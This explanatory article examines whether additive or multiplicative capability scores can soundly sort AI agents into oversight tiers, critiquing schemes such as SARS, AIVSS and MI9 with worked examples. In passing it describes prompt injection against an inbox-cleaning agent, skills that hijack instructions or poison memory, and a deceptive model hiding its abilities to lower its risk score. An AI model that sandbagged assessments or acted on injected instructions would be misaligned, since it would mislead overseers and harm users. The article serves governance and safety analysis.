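# Can additive capability scores sort AI agents into risk tiers?

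## What does it mean to score an AI agent and assign it a risk tier?

Companies and governments now run many AI agents and have to decide how closely to watch each one. In many governance schemes, an assessor rates the agent on several properties, such as its autonomy, its access to tools and whether it keeps memory between sessions. The assessor then adds up the ratings and uses the total to assign the agent to a risk tier, which determines the controls. An agent in the lowest tier might need only an entry in a register, while one in the highest might need a human to approve every serious action. Whether a sum is a sound basis for that decision is mostly a question about measurement, and statisticians and decision theorists were working on it long before AI agents existed.

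### The agent and its factors

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this software "scaffolding". It includes tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser, plus the code that connects them to the model. The report also distinguishes models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface and web access. An agent is a system in this sense, so two agents can share a model and have little else in common.

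*SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple hypothetical agent, an inbox cleaner. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the agent searches the user's mailbox and deletes whatever matches. The paper scores "skills", add-on modules that give an agent new abilities, so the inbox cleaner is an agent with that one skill. It might interpret "clear out the old invoices" too broadly and delete some that the tax office will want. Or someone might slip text into the request that makes the agent do something else, an attack known as prompt injection.

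A capability factor is one rated property of an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose four: autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy (roughly, how much the agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They grade each on its own scale and report the grades separately in an "agentic profile". Most of the problems with tiers arise later, when someone adds the grades together.

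### Why anyone wants tiers

A single inbox-cleaning agent doesn't need a score, because a competent reviewer could look at it for an hour and say what controls it should have. But US Defense Department staff built over 103,000 agents in less than five weeks with one Google tool, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026). At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take one person more than nine working years. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office, CDAO (2026), put the number at hundreds of thousands within the platform's first six months. Many of these agents are probably trivial, since Breaking Defense also reported 1.1 million sessions, or about eleven per agent. Tiers would help reviewers spend their time on agents that can move money, for example, rather than on throwaway summarisers.

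Private firms expect the same problem. Gartner (2026) predicts that the average Fortune Global 500 company will have over 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Gartner sells advice on the subject, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The firm recommends the usual steps of building an inventory of agents first, then matching the controls to the risk each one presents.

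More reviewers would only partly help. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies that deploy agents, warns that at high volume human checkpoints can become routine approvals, because tired reviewers start to defer to the agent. Uniform rules also fail. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a single standard for very different agents restricts some needlessly and leaves dangerous gaps in the rules for others.

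An agent's tier determines which controls apply to it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists ten principles for managing agent risk, including least privilege (an agent gets only the permissions its job requires), traceable identity, interruptibility and human oversight. For the inbox cleaner, least privilege could mean permission to move mail to a holding folder but not to delete it. Each control adds expense, delay or inconvenience, so an organisation wants to impose the burdensome ones only where the danger justifies them.

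### Ability, permission and harm

Danger scores often conflate what the model can do, what the deployment lets it do, and how much harm to expect as a result.

The first depends on the model. A better model makes better plans and fewer blunders, whatever it has access to. The second depends on tools, permissions and data. Stein (2026) argues in *How are AI agents used?* that tools define an agent's action space, the set of actions open to it. In Stein's account, the model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, and the tools determine whether that tendency can lead to harmful acts. Stein collected 177,436 tools published for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to outside software. Tools that modify something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

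The third concept is expected harm. To calculate it, an assessor would in principle list the bad outcomes, multiply the probability of each by its severity, and add up the products. Stein distinguishes expected harm from the action space, writing that a large action space "does not itself constitute harm".

The inbox cleaner shows why the model, its deployment and the expected harm need to be distinguished. Without permission to delete, it can still find every old newsletter but can no longer destroy anything, so this narrower deployment lowers the expected harm even though the model is the same. With that permission restored, the expected harm is much higher on a lawyer's mailbox than on an account used for shopping receipts, even though the model and permissions are identical. The World Economic Forum similarly argues that the same underlying agent can carry very different risks for a company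 depending on whether it can send messages outside the firm, alter records, export data or trigger payments. In its playbook, teams therefore specify the system's architecture before they settle its risk class.

### From a profile to a tier

Suppose an assessor has rated an agent on *n* factors. The full list of ratings, x₁ to xₙ, is the agent's profile. Any single number built from several measures of different things is a composite indicator, and the simplest kind is the additive score:

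S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each w is a weight, the multiplier on its factor. The designers then choose cut-offs, c₁ < c₂ < c₃ and so on, and the rule is that an agent belongs to tier k if its score lies between two neighbouring cut-offs: cₖ₋₁ ≤ S < cₖ. (The lowest tier has no floor and the highest no ceiling.)

Hossain and colleagues work this through for the inbox cleaner, with five factors that each run from 0 to 3.

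| Factor | Reason for the rating | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction fidelity risk | The user's text flows unchecked into the search-and-delete instruction | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Data gravity | Mailboxes hold personal data | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Action irreversibility | Deletion is permanent | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Blast radius | Harm stays within one user's mailbox | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Chain amplification | Read-then-delete combines badly with skills that smuggle data out | 2 | 2 | 4 |

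The products add up to 19.5. The highest possible sum is 27, so Hossain and colleagues divide by 2.7 to get a scale from 0 to 10. The inbox cleaner scores about 7.2, which puts it in the High tier, because their cut-offs between Low, Medium, High and Critical are 4, 7 and 9.

The weights determine how much a change in one factor offsets a change in another. One step of blast radius adds 2 to the sum and one step of data gravity adds 1.5, so lowering blast radius by one step more than cancels raising data gravity by one step. Every additive score lets low ratings offset high ones in this way, a property called compensation.

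The table also mixes the three things from the previous section. None of the five factors measures the model's ability. Irreversibility describes what the deployment permits. Blast radius describes how far the damage would spread, which is already part of the harm, and the top level of data gravity refers to the "severe legal or security consequences" of a leak. Adding up these ratings doesn't measure capability or estimate expected harm, so the designers have to explain what the sum does measure.

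### Ranking and sorting

Reviewers can use a score to rank agents or to sort them. Ranking puts the agents in order, so reviewers can start at the top and work down until they run out of time. Sorting compares each agent with fixed standards and assigns it to a category, such as a risk tier.

Ranking agents is less sensitive to scoring errors than sorting them into tiers. Adding a point to every agent's score, or stretching the scale, doesn't change their order. But if the cut-offs stay the same, an extra point moves every agent between 6 and 7 from Medium to High. A ranking is also relative, so some agent always comes top, even if all of them are harmless. An agent's tier should not depend on which other agents are being scored. If every agent is dangerous, all of them belong in the top tier.

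For scores to sort agents into tiers, a 7.2 has to mean the same thing for an inbox cleaner as for a trading agent, and the same this year as next, because both agents will get the same controls. It also has to mean the same thing whoever did the rating, which is hard to ensure. In the rubric that Hossain and colleagues publish, a blast radius of 0 covers harm confined to the requesting user's private resources, and 1 covers harm to a bounded group such as a shared workspace. One person's mailbox looks like a 0, but their worked example gives the inbox cleaner a 1. With a 0, it would score 6.5 and land in Medium. A company with several assessors should expect some to choose 0 and others 1.

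Hossain and colleagues use language models as the assessors, so their ratings can be compared directly. On one labelled set of skills, three of the four models tested gave average scores between 5.0 and 5.6, in the Medium band. The fourth, Mixtral-8x7B, averaged 1.7, well inside Low. That is an extreme case, since Mixtral gave at least half the skills a zero and would produce a poor ranking too. By contrast, an assessor who is consistently half a point harsher than a colleague will produce the same ranking but a different set of High-risk agents. Hossain and colleagues accept that scores are comparable only when the same model assigns them. They advise users to rank with the continuous score and "gate with the band", although gating depends much more on the score's exact value than ranking does.

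### The standard methodology

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, written jointly with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and published in 2008, is a standard reference for people who build composite indicators. It covers indices that compare and rank countries on matters such as competitiveness or innovation, and it sets out ten steps. The builder starts with a theoretical framework, selects the data, fills in missing values and studies how the measures relate to one another. The builder then normalises the measures to put them on comparable scales, and weights and adds them. After that, the builder tests how much the results move when the choices change, goes back to the underlying data to see what drives the scores, checks the index against other indicators and decides how to present it.

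The handbook leaves the arithmetic until the sixth step and requires the steps to be taken in order. The first step is to build a framework that defines the thing to be measured, divides it into parts and gives a reason for including each measure, because "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". Gross domestic product is the handbook's example of a sum with a good framework. It adds up very different goods, but the weights reflect relative prices, and economic theory explains why prices are the right weights. The handbook also warns against mixing inputs with outputs. An index of innovation performance should count new products and leave out research spending, which is only an attempt to produce them. In much the same way, permissions are an input and damage is an output, but the inbox cleaner's score counts both.

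Agent scores have no equivalent of prices for setting weights. Hossain and colleagues call their weights a design choice and give two kinds of reason for them. The first is that the three factors with the higher weight most directly govern the harm an agent can do, which is the sort of reason a framework should supply. The second is that conventional code scanners miss those three factors, while the other two overlap with CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. The second reason is sensible for a score that reviewers read next to a CVSS score, but we cannot use it to work out how much harm each further step on a factor adds.

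The handbook describes a long dispute among statisticians over whether to combine indicators into a single score. "Aggregators" think the score captures something real and gets policymakers' attention, while "non-aggregators" would publish only a good set of indicators, mainly because they find the weights arbitrary. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles in effect take the non-aggregators' approach to AI agents. The handbook does not settle the dispute, but it recommends treating a composite score as a way to start a discussion. A risk tier usually ends the discussion, because it determines which controls apply. And since the handbook is about ranking countries, none of its ten steps covers where to put a cut-off.

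## Which schemes score agents this way?

Most published schemes for scoring agents use aggregate scores. But they differ in what they score, and several that people might loosely call agent scores rate something larger or smaller than an agent.

The largest unit these schemes score is a whole AI model or system. *Beyond Compute* (Watson, 2025) scores those so that regulators don't have to rely on computing power alone. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a governance framework from researchers at the bank Barclays, scores agents. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) scores automated financial systems, some of which are agents. Hossain and colleagues use the Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS), which gave the inbox cleaner 7.2, to rate single skills. The smallest unit is a vulnerability, a specific weakness that an attacker could exploit.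 OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, scores these in version 0.8 of its *AIVSS Scoring System* (2026).

| Scheme | What it scores | Factors and ratings | Cut-offs | What a higher tier brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | AI model or system | 13, rated 0 to 10 | None | Not specified |
| Wang and colleagues, Agency-Risk Index | Agent | 12, rated 0 to 3 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 | More frequent monitoring, tougher containment |
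| OWASP, AIVSS | Vulnerability | 10, rated 0, 0.5 or 1, on top of a CVSS score | 4, 7, 9 | Earlier repair, deeper review before release |
| Hossain and colleagues, SARS | Skill | 5, rated 0 to 3 | 4, 7, 9 | Closer review, possible block on publication |
| Aldridge and Krawciw, Agentic Risk Score | Financial system | 4, rated 1 to 3 | 2.5 | Mandatory drift monitor and kill switch |

The Responsible AI Institute's *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) also totals and averages its ratings on the way to a tier.

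### Watson's thirteen factors

Watson argues that developers can make a system much more capable without more training compute, for example by adding tools or letting the model reason for longer, and proposes a weighted sum of thirteen factors instead. Emergent capabilities and autonomy carry 11% each. Algorithmic efficiency, the compute needed to run the model, and open-source availability carry 9% each, and value alignment and deceptiveness carry 8% each. Training compute, the model's architecture and size, and novel architectures carry 7% each, distributed training carries 6%, and training data and tool use carry 4% each. Each factor is rated from 0 to 10, so the total also runs from 0 to 10.

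The low weight on tools is odd, because Watson warns that developers can make a model act as an agent through software alone, without retraining, and calls this a risk of sudden advances. Yet giving a model with no tools every tool adds at most 0.4 to its score. Some of the change would also count towards autonomy, but the two factors together can add only 1.5 points out of 10. A regulator using this score would notice a new training method more readily than a new set of permissions.

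A more basic problem with the value alignment factor is that its direction is unclear. Watson describes it as a measure of how well a system's goals match human values, so a better-aligned system gets a higher total. A more deceptive system also gets a higher total, even though more deception is worse. A perfectly aligned system that never deceives anyone (0.8 for alignment, 0 for deceptiveness) therefore gets the same total as a wholly misaligned system that is as deceptive as possible (0 for alignment, 0.8 for deceptiveness), if their ratings on the other eleven factors are identical.

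Perhaps assessors should reverse the alignment scale, in which case the first system would get 0 from these two factors and the second 1.6. Or perhaps alignment counts as one more ability, since the total is called the "AI Capability Assessment Score". The paper doesn't specify which reading is correct, and both are defensible. But regulators can't use a total that mixes good and bad properties to identify which systems need tighter control.

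### The Agency-Risk Index

Wang and colleagues group their twelve criteria into three dimensions. Autonomy covers planning, goal-setting, resource use and decision authority. Adaptability covers how far the agent changes its strategy, learns from results, and adjusts to new surroundings and to the people it deals with. Continuity covers memory and other state that lasts between sessions. An agent scores 0 on decision authority, for instance, if a human approves every action, and 3 if it decides for itself and reports afterwards.

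They average the criteria within each dimension, then average the three dimensions. Since every dimension has four criteria, this comes to

ARI = (sum of the twelve ratings) / 36

and the cut-offs fall at 9, 18 and 27 points. Wang and colleagues write that they weight the dimensions equally rather than the individual criteria, but with four criteria in each, there is no difference.

Wang and colleagues weight the three dimensions equally because each poses its own problem and needs its own kind of oversight. Autonomy calls for authorisation controls, adaptability for monitoring of behaviour, and continuity for checks on what the agent stores. This is a reason to report the three scores separately rather than add them. Wang and colleagues point out that a highly autonomous agent that can't adapt is risky in a different way from a highly adaptive agent that keeps no memory. Those two agents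 can get the same index, so the index doesn't show which controls each one needs.

An agent's tier matters most when something goes wrong, because *MI9* prescribes a harsher response to the same violation if the agent is in a higher tier. It has four levels of containment: extra monitoring with human checkpoints, a block on new plans, the loss of some tools, and isolation in an environment where tool calls have no real effect.

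None of the twelve criteria covers how sensitive the agent's data is or how much damage its tools could do. If the inbox cleaner lost its permission to delete mail, none of its ratings would have to change. A separate part of *MI9* reduces this gap by checking permissions while the agent runs. But the index measures how agent-like a system is, which is narrower than the "risk" in its name. Wang and colleagues tested how well *MI9* caught and blocked violations in 1,033 synthetic scenarios, but not whether the tiers put the right agents together.

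### Scoring a vulnerability

In AIVSS, the sum is only one step in a longer formula. An assessor starts with the CVSS base score B of a particular flaw, from 0 to 10. The assessor then rates ten properties of the agent as absent (0), partial (0.5) or full (1), and adds them up to get F. The properties are autonomy, tools, control through natural language, awareness of context, unpredictability, opacity, persistent memory, changeable identity, work with other agents, and self-modification. All ten count equally. The rest of the calculation is

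uplift = (10 − B) × (F / 10) × T

AIVSS = (B + uplift) × M

T is 1 if the flaw is under active attack, 0.97 if someone has shown that an attack works, and 0.5 if an attack is only theoretical. M is 1 for weak defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

The flaw's CVSS score is the minimum, and the sum of the agent's properties determines what fraction of the gap between that score and 10 is added to it. OWASP gives the example of an attacker who slowly shifts the goals of a long-running assistant over many conversations. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1 (Low). The assistant's properties add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, and the final score is 7.1 (High). In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent, because patching the flaw would barely help.

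That advice is sensible, but the formula makes it hard for a flaw in a capable agent to score low. When F is 7.5, as in three of OWASP's ten worked examples, and T and M have their default values of 0.97 and 1, a flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 gets an AIVSS score of 7.3. Every flaw in such an agent is therefore rated High or Critical. CVSS alone puts four of the ten examples in Medium or Low, while AIVSS puts seven in Critical and three in High, which gives a team little help in deciding what to fix first.

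The defence multiplier, by contrast, can lower a score sharply. Scores cannot exceed 10 before the multiplication, so the maximum is 8.3 with partial defences and 6.7 with strong ones. A flaw with partial defences can therefore never be rated Critical, and one with strong defences can never be rated High, however dangerous the agent. OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier for strong defences provisional, pending data from real deployments. It took the cut-offs between ratings from CVSS for consistency.

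An AIVSS score also starts from a flaw, so an agent with no known flaws has no score, whatever it can do. OWASP nonetheless recommends that a committee use AIVSS scores and its own judgment to class each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk before release. The class determines how much testing the agent gets, whether it needs extra human safeguards and whether senior managers must approve it. OWASP warns against averaging scores across flaws, so the committee must decide how to turn a list of flaw scores into one class for the agent.

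### Scoring a skill

Hossain and colleagues use SARS on a public leaderboard of skills from open marketplaces. A reviewer can filter for the High and Critical bands or export the results to decide what may be published. In May 2026, only 48 of 1,299 evaluations scored High or Critical, so the inbox cleaner's 7.2 would put it among the top 4%.

Hossain and colleagues publish average ratings for seven categories of malicious skill, including ones that hijack an agent's instructions or poison its memory. The formula gives those averages scores between 5.1 and 6.6, all Medium and all below the inbox cleaner's score, even though the inbox cleaner is a legitimate mail tool. This makes sense if SARS measures how much harm a skill could do in the wrong circumstances, but not if it is supposed to detect bad intentions.

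The companion paper, *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026), uses the same formula but labels the bands Benign, Suspicious (from 4) and Malicious (from 7). Under these labels, the inbox cleaner is Malicious, while the average skill that poisons an agent's memory is only Suspicious. The leaderboard version is better because "High" can at least describe a tool that is dangerous without being hostile.

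The companion paper also gives its own reason for the lower weights on data sensitivity and irreversibility. It says both factors "amplify the impact of any exploit", but neither gives an attacker a way in. If so, the formula should multiply the other ratings by these factors instead of adding them, so that they have no effect when there is no attack to amplify. In SARS, irreversible actions add the same 4.5 points to the weighted sum whether or not anyone could hijack the skill.

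### The finance score

Aldridge and Krawciw rate autonomy, reversibility, blast radius and "policy mutability rate", which is how quickly a system's decision rules change in use, for instance because the firm keeps retraining it. Each institution picks its own weights, which must add up to 1, so the score stays between 1 and 3:

ARS = w₁ × autonomy + w₂ × reversibility + w₃ × blast radius + w₄ × mutability

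A score of 2.5 or more makes two engineering controls mandatory. One is a monitor that raises an alarm when a live system's decisions drift from the behaviour the firm validated. The other is a kill switch tied to the model's internal confidence signals. Aldridge and Krawciw call the cut-off provisional.

With equal weights, a system needs at least 10 of the 12 possible points to reach 2.5. Aldridge and Krawciw rate four sample systems, giving some of the ratings as ranges. A trading agent that keeps learning while it trades scores 2.5 to 2.75, just enough to trigger the controls. A conventional rules engine scores 1.5 to 1.75. A strategy that trades on language-model readings of the news, one of the paper's main case studies, scores 1.75 to 2.25. Even with the highest ratings in its range, that strategy would reach 2.5 only if an institution put half of the weight on blast radius.

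The paper doesn't define the levels of each factor, so a 3 for reversibility could mean easy or hard to reverse. It probably means hard, since higher scores on the other three factors all mean more risk.

### One inbox cleaner, two answers

On that reading, the inbox cleaner gets roughly a 3 for autonomy, because it deletes mail without asking, and a 3 for reversibility, because the mail can't be recovered. It gets a 1 for blast radius, because the harm stays in one mailbox, and a 1 for mutability, because nothing retrains it. With equal weights its score is 2.0, well below the cut-off. If a 3 meant easy to reverse, the score would drop to 1.5. SARS, however, puts the same agent in the High tier.

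The cut-offs explain little of this difference. They are about equally strict, since the High tier in SARS starts 70% of the way up its scale and the finance cut-off is 75% of the way up. The inbox cleaner gets 72% of the way up the SARS scale but only 50% of the way up the finance scale. The ratings also don't conflict where the schemes overlap, as both rate the inbox cleaner at the top for irreversibility and low for blast radius.

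Most of the gap comes from the other factors. The inbox cleaner gets 13 of its 19.5 SARS points from instruction fidelity, data gravity and chain amplification, which have no counterparts in the finance score. The finance score includes mutability instead, and the inbox cleaner gets the lowest possible rating on it.

Each choice suits its purpose. Hossain and colleagues want to help people decide whether to install a stranger's code from a public marketplace, so it matters a great deal whether an attacker could take the skill over. Aldridge and Krawciw worry about systems that keep changing after the firm has validated them. A drift monitor would have little to detect in an inbox cleaner that never changes, so it is reasonable to conclude that the agent needs a careful check before installation but no drift monitor.

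The difference in purpose doesn't excuse everything, though, because the finance cut-off also decides whether a system must have a kill switch. A kill switch is useful on any system that can permanently delete someone's mail, however rarely the system's rules change. Low mutability is a reason to skip the monitor, but adding the scores makes it count against requiring a kill switch too. An institution could fix this case by putting at least three quarters of the weight on autonomy and reversibility, which would raise the inbox cleaner's score to 2.5, but that would leave little weight for the mutability that Aldridge and Krawciw set out to catch.

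### Multiplying instead of adding

Some designers multiply the ratings. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) is the best-known example, from a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Its formula is

risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

where criticality is how much the company depends on the system, and impact is the most harm that one bad event could plausibly do. The arithmetic needs some care. The document describes a five-point scale but then shows one with three levels, and it prints 48 as the score of an agent rated 3, 2, 3 and 3. The right answer is 54, and no four ratings from 1 to 3 multiply to 48.

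The slip does not affect the tiers, because the Cloud Security Alliance sets no numerical cut-offs. It describes Low, Medium and High risk in words, according to the worst plausible outcome. A low-risk system needs a basic subset of the Alliance's more than 240 controls, a medium-risk system needs most of them, and a high-risk system needs nearly all the relevant ones. The Alliance also tells assessors to keep the separate ratings, because two vendors with the same score can have very different "risk shapes".

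*ACRS*, a scoring model from the software vendor Gamut, multiplies four very similar factors, each rated on three levels, for a maximum score of 81. It does set cut-offs: Low runs up to 9, Medium from 9 to 37, and High from 37 upwards. Gamut rightly argues that multiplying makes the risk score grow quickly when several factors are high at once, which is an advantage over adding them.

But a product also lets low ratings offset high ones. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so multiplying ratings ranks agents in the same order as adding the logarithms of their ratings. Cutting one rating from 3 to 1 divides the score by three. With ratings of 1, 2 or 3, the only possible scores above 37 are 54 and 81, so an agent needs at least three 3s and nothing below a 2 to count as High. Only 5 of the 81 possible profiles meet that standard. An agent might have the top rating for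 autonomy, access and potential harm, but get a 1 on the remaining factor because the company could easily manage without it. Its score would be 3 × 3 × 3 × 1 = 27, which is Medium, even though being easy to manage without doesn't limit the damage it can do.

Using the Cloud Security Alliance's factors, the inbox cleaner might get 1 for criticality, 3 for autonomy, 2 for permission and 1 for impact. These multiply to 6, which would be Low in Gamut's bands. The Alliance also lists an inbox-organising agent among its low-risk examples, although that agent runs in a sandbox and only sorts messages and drafts replies.

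Other schemes combine addition and multiplication. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) starts with a sum modelled on AIVSS and multiplies it by up to two when an agent has certain risky pairs of properties. *Recursive Governance* (2026) adds a term for the agent's tools to the product of two other ratings. The most elaborate scheme is probably *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025), which covers 29 groups of vulnerabilities derived from more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents. It multiplies likelihood by impact, adjusts the result for factors such as the regulatory setting and the place of deployment, and then runs simulations to see how much the score could vary.

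### Why add at all?

The designers chose such simple formulas mostly for practical reasons, such as transparency and speed. The companion paper to SARS describes its aim as a "single, interpretable risk estimate", and anyone can redo the inbox cleaner's sum on paper and see which factors raised it. Quadri reports that scoring an agent almost always takes less than a millisecond, so software can do it while the agent is working.

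Auditability comes up most often. Hossain and colleagues stress that an auditor can check every rating against a written rubric and trace it through the formula to the final label. OWASP likewise expects auditors to use AIVSS as a consistent framework. Quadri attaches a fixed code to each multiplier so an auditor can see which pair of properties raised the score.

These are advantages over an unexplained verdict from an expert or a language model, but not over other explicit rules. The rule "Any agent that can permanently delete data is High risk" is just as quick to apply and easier to audit. Checking an assessor's addition also doesn't show that the sum was the right thing to calculate.

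Hossain and colleagues keep SARS separate from the CVSS score and the language model's verdict because the three "answer different questions and disagree informatively". They argue convincingly that a merged score would hide skills that look harmless as code but are dangerous when an agent uses them. The same reasoning applies to the five factors that SARS combines. If their other ratings match, a skill that anyone can hijack but that can harm only its own user gets the same score as one that nobody can hijack but whose mistakes reach other companies.

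## How can a sum hide a dangerous agent?

A sum can hide a dangerous agent because low scores on some traits can offset an extreme score on another. An agent with three mild traits and an agent with one extreme trait can both total 3, and they land in the same tier because the tier depends only on the total.

### What the weights trade

Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, work out the exchange rate between two factors in a weighted sum. Suppose an agent's rating on factor j goes up by one point. The additive score goes up by wⱼ. To bring the score back to where it was, the rating on some other factor r has to fall by an amount s, where

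wⱼ − wᵣ × s = 0, so s = wⱼ / wᵣ

They call this the substitution rate. It doesn't depend on the agent's ratings, so it is the same at the bottom of a scale as at the top. It also stays the same whatever the agent's other ratings are. The OECD handbook calls this property preference independence and describes it as a very strong condition. For example, a step of autonomy has to be worth the same number of steps of memory whether the agent can move money or only read weather reports.

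Watson's thirteen-factor score gives deceptiveness 8% of the weight and the compute needed to run the model 9%, so a drop of about 0.89 points (0.08 / 0.09) on running compute cancels a one-point rise in deceptiveness. Going from 0 to 10 on deceptiveness adds 0.8 points to a total out of 10, which a drop of 8.9 points on running compute offsets. A model that never deceives anyone can therefore get the same total as one that deceives as thoroughly as possible, if the second needs much less compute to run. But needing less compute also makes a model easier to spread, so it doesn't make up for dishonesty.

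Watson also warns that a deceptive model may hide its abilities by "playing dumb". Emergent capabilities carry 11% of the weight, so a model that fakes its rating on that factor down by 8 points takes 0.88 points off its total, more than the 0.8 added for being deceptive. Its total is then lower than that of an equally able honest model. Here, compensation between factors lets a dangerous property lower the total, because deceptiveness undermines the other ratings as well as being one of them.

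### Trades nobody would accept

Munda and Nardo point out that a weighted sum implies complete substitutability. In an environmental index, for instance, clean air can make up for a loss of drinking water. Adding the scores allows this even if the designers didn't intend it.

The OECD handbook takes the same position and extends it to geometric aggregation, which multiplies the indicators instead of adding them. In both cases the weights express trade-offs, even if the designers intended something else. If an analyst decides that a gain on one indicator must not make up for a loss on another, the handbook advises against both methods.

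The handbook does present the geometric mean as a compromise, but applying that advice to agents is risky. It compares two countries on four indicators. The first has values of 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the second has 6, 6, 6 and 6. With equal weights both average 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. When high values are good, this is an improvement, since the first country's three weak indicators lower its score.

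When high values are dangerous, the effect is the wrong way round. An agent with one extreme rating now gets 2.14, and an agent that is moderate on everything gets 6. Schemes that multiply danger ratings have the same problem. With four ratings from 1 to 3, a profile of 3, 1, 1, 1 has a product of 3 and a profile of 2, 2, 1, 1 has a product of 4, although both sum to 6. To get the protection the handbook describes, designers would first have to reverse the scales so that a high number means safe.

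Plain sums of agent ratings produce similar ties. Under the formula in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, a skill with a 1 on all five factors scores 9 / 2.7, or 3.3. A skill with the top ratings for data sensitivity and irreversibility and 0 on everything else gets the same score, and both get the label "Benign". The second skill could be a tool that manages someone's only copy of their encryption keys. Nobody can hijack it and the harm stays with one user, but a single mistake could destroy the keys permanently.

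### A proof for every set of weights

Changing the weights would fix that example but create others. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves this for software that reads invoices and bank statements, which can get nearly every character right and still turn 1,250.00 into 12,500.00. For any positive weights and any factor designated as critical, there are two systems where the one with the better score is worse on that factor.

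Lonkar's ratings measure quality, so a higher rating is better. To state the proof for danger ratings, let the weights add up to 1, let each rating run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (worst), and call the critical factor j.

- Agent A has a 1 on factor j and a 0 on everything else, so its score is wⱼ.
- Agent B has the same rating b on every factor, with b somewhere between wⱼ and 1. The weights add up to 1, so its score is b.

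Since b is greater than wⱼ, A gets the lower danger score, even though A's rating on the critical factor is 1 and B's is only b. Such a b always exists between wⱼ and 1, because with two or more positive weights, each weight is less than 1.

This alone doesn't show that the ordering is wrong. If the critical factor j has 90% of the weight, b has to be above 0.9, so B is almost as bad as A on that factor and terrible on all the others. Few people would object to that ordering. The other factors can together contribute at most 1 − wⱼ to the score, so the largest gap on factor j they can hide is (1 − wⱼ) / wⱼ. That is a ninth of the scale when j has 90% of the weight, and the whole scale when j has 50% or less.

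Only one factor can have more than half the weight, so designers can protect at most one this way. Two real schemes don't protect any, since the largest weight in Watson's score is 11% and the ten agent properties in OWASP's AIVSS get 10% each.

Lonkar accepts using a composite score to rank systems that have passed a separate check on the critical factors, but the score should not be used to decide whether they pass. Tier assignment usually breaks this rule, because an agent placed in the lowest tier has in effect passed a safety check based only on the sum.

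A scheme can follow Lonkar's advice and still use a score. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates how well a released agent is engineered on 40 criteria, such as whether it can run without limit and whether it controls consequential actions. Every 12.5 points of a weighted score earn one level, called a "stripe", but separate gates set minimum requirements. An agent cannot get more than two stripes, however high its score, until it has demonstrated its safety behaviours in actual runs.

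Naik and colleagues tried this on 30 public agents and found that the results depended on the thresholds for the levels, not the weights. Their method was partly responsible, since they looked only at code and documentation, which ruled out anything above two stripes. Still, arguments about weights matter much less when a good score can't make up for failing a safety requirement.

### One flaw in three agents

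In AIVSS, ten properties of an agent raise the score of any flaw found in it. Suppose three agents have the same flaw, with a CVSS score of 5.0. Someone has shown that an attack works, so the threat multiplier is 0.97. None of the agents has effective defences.

Agent X is an operations agent. An engineer types a request in ordinary language, and X runs commands on the company's live systems without asking anyone. It has broad, powerful tools but no memory and no contact with other agents. It behaves the same way every time and logs everything.

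Agent Y forecasts demand from a wide range of sensor data. It remembers past months, works with a large group of other agents, gives variable answers and can't explain them. But it takes only structured inputs and has only read access, and a person decides what to do with each forecast.

Agent Z is an office assistant that has some of each capability, within strict limits. It acts on its own only in a sandbox, uses a short list of approved tools, remembers one session at a time and can change only its own settings.

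| Property | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tools | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Control through natural language | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Awareness of context | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unpredictability | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Opacity | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Persistent memory | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Changeable identity | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Work with other agents | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 3 | 5 | 5 |
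| Score | 6.5 (Medium) | 7.4 (High) | 7.4 (High) |

The uplift is 5 × 0.3 × 0.97, or about 1.5, for X and 5 × 0.5 × 0.97, or about 2.4, for Y. OWASP tells teams to ignore small differences within a band but act on differences that cross a boundary, so a team that follows the scores will fix Y's flaw before X's.

For many flaws that order is wrong. OWASP's document includes a table of the properties that matter most for each of its ten core risks. For tool misuse, the first risk, they are autonomy, tools and natural language. X has all three in full, while Y has none. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a privileged agent misreads an instruction to clear a cache as an instruction to delete the root directory. X could make that mistake, but Y couldn't. X's excellent logs would show how the data was lost but wouldn't prevent the loss. The formula doesn't use the table, which is only guidance for assessors.

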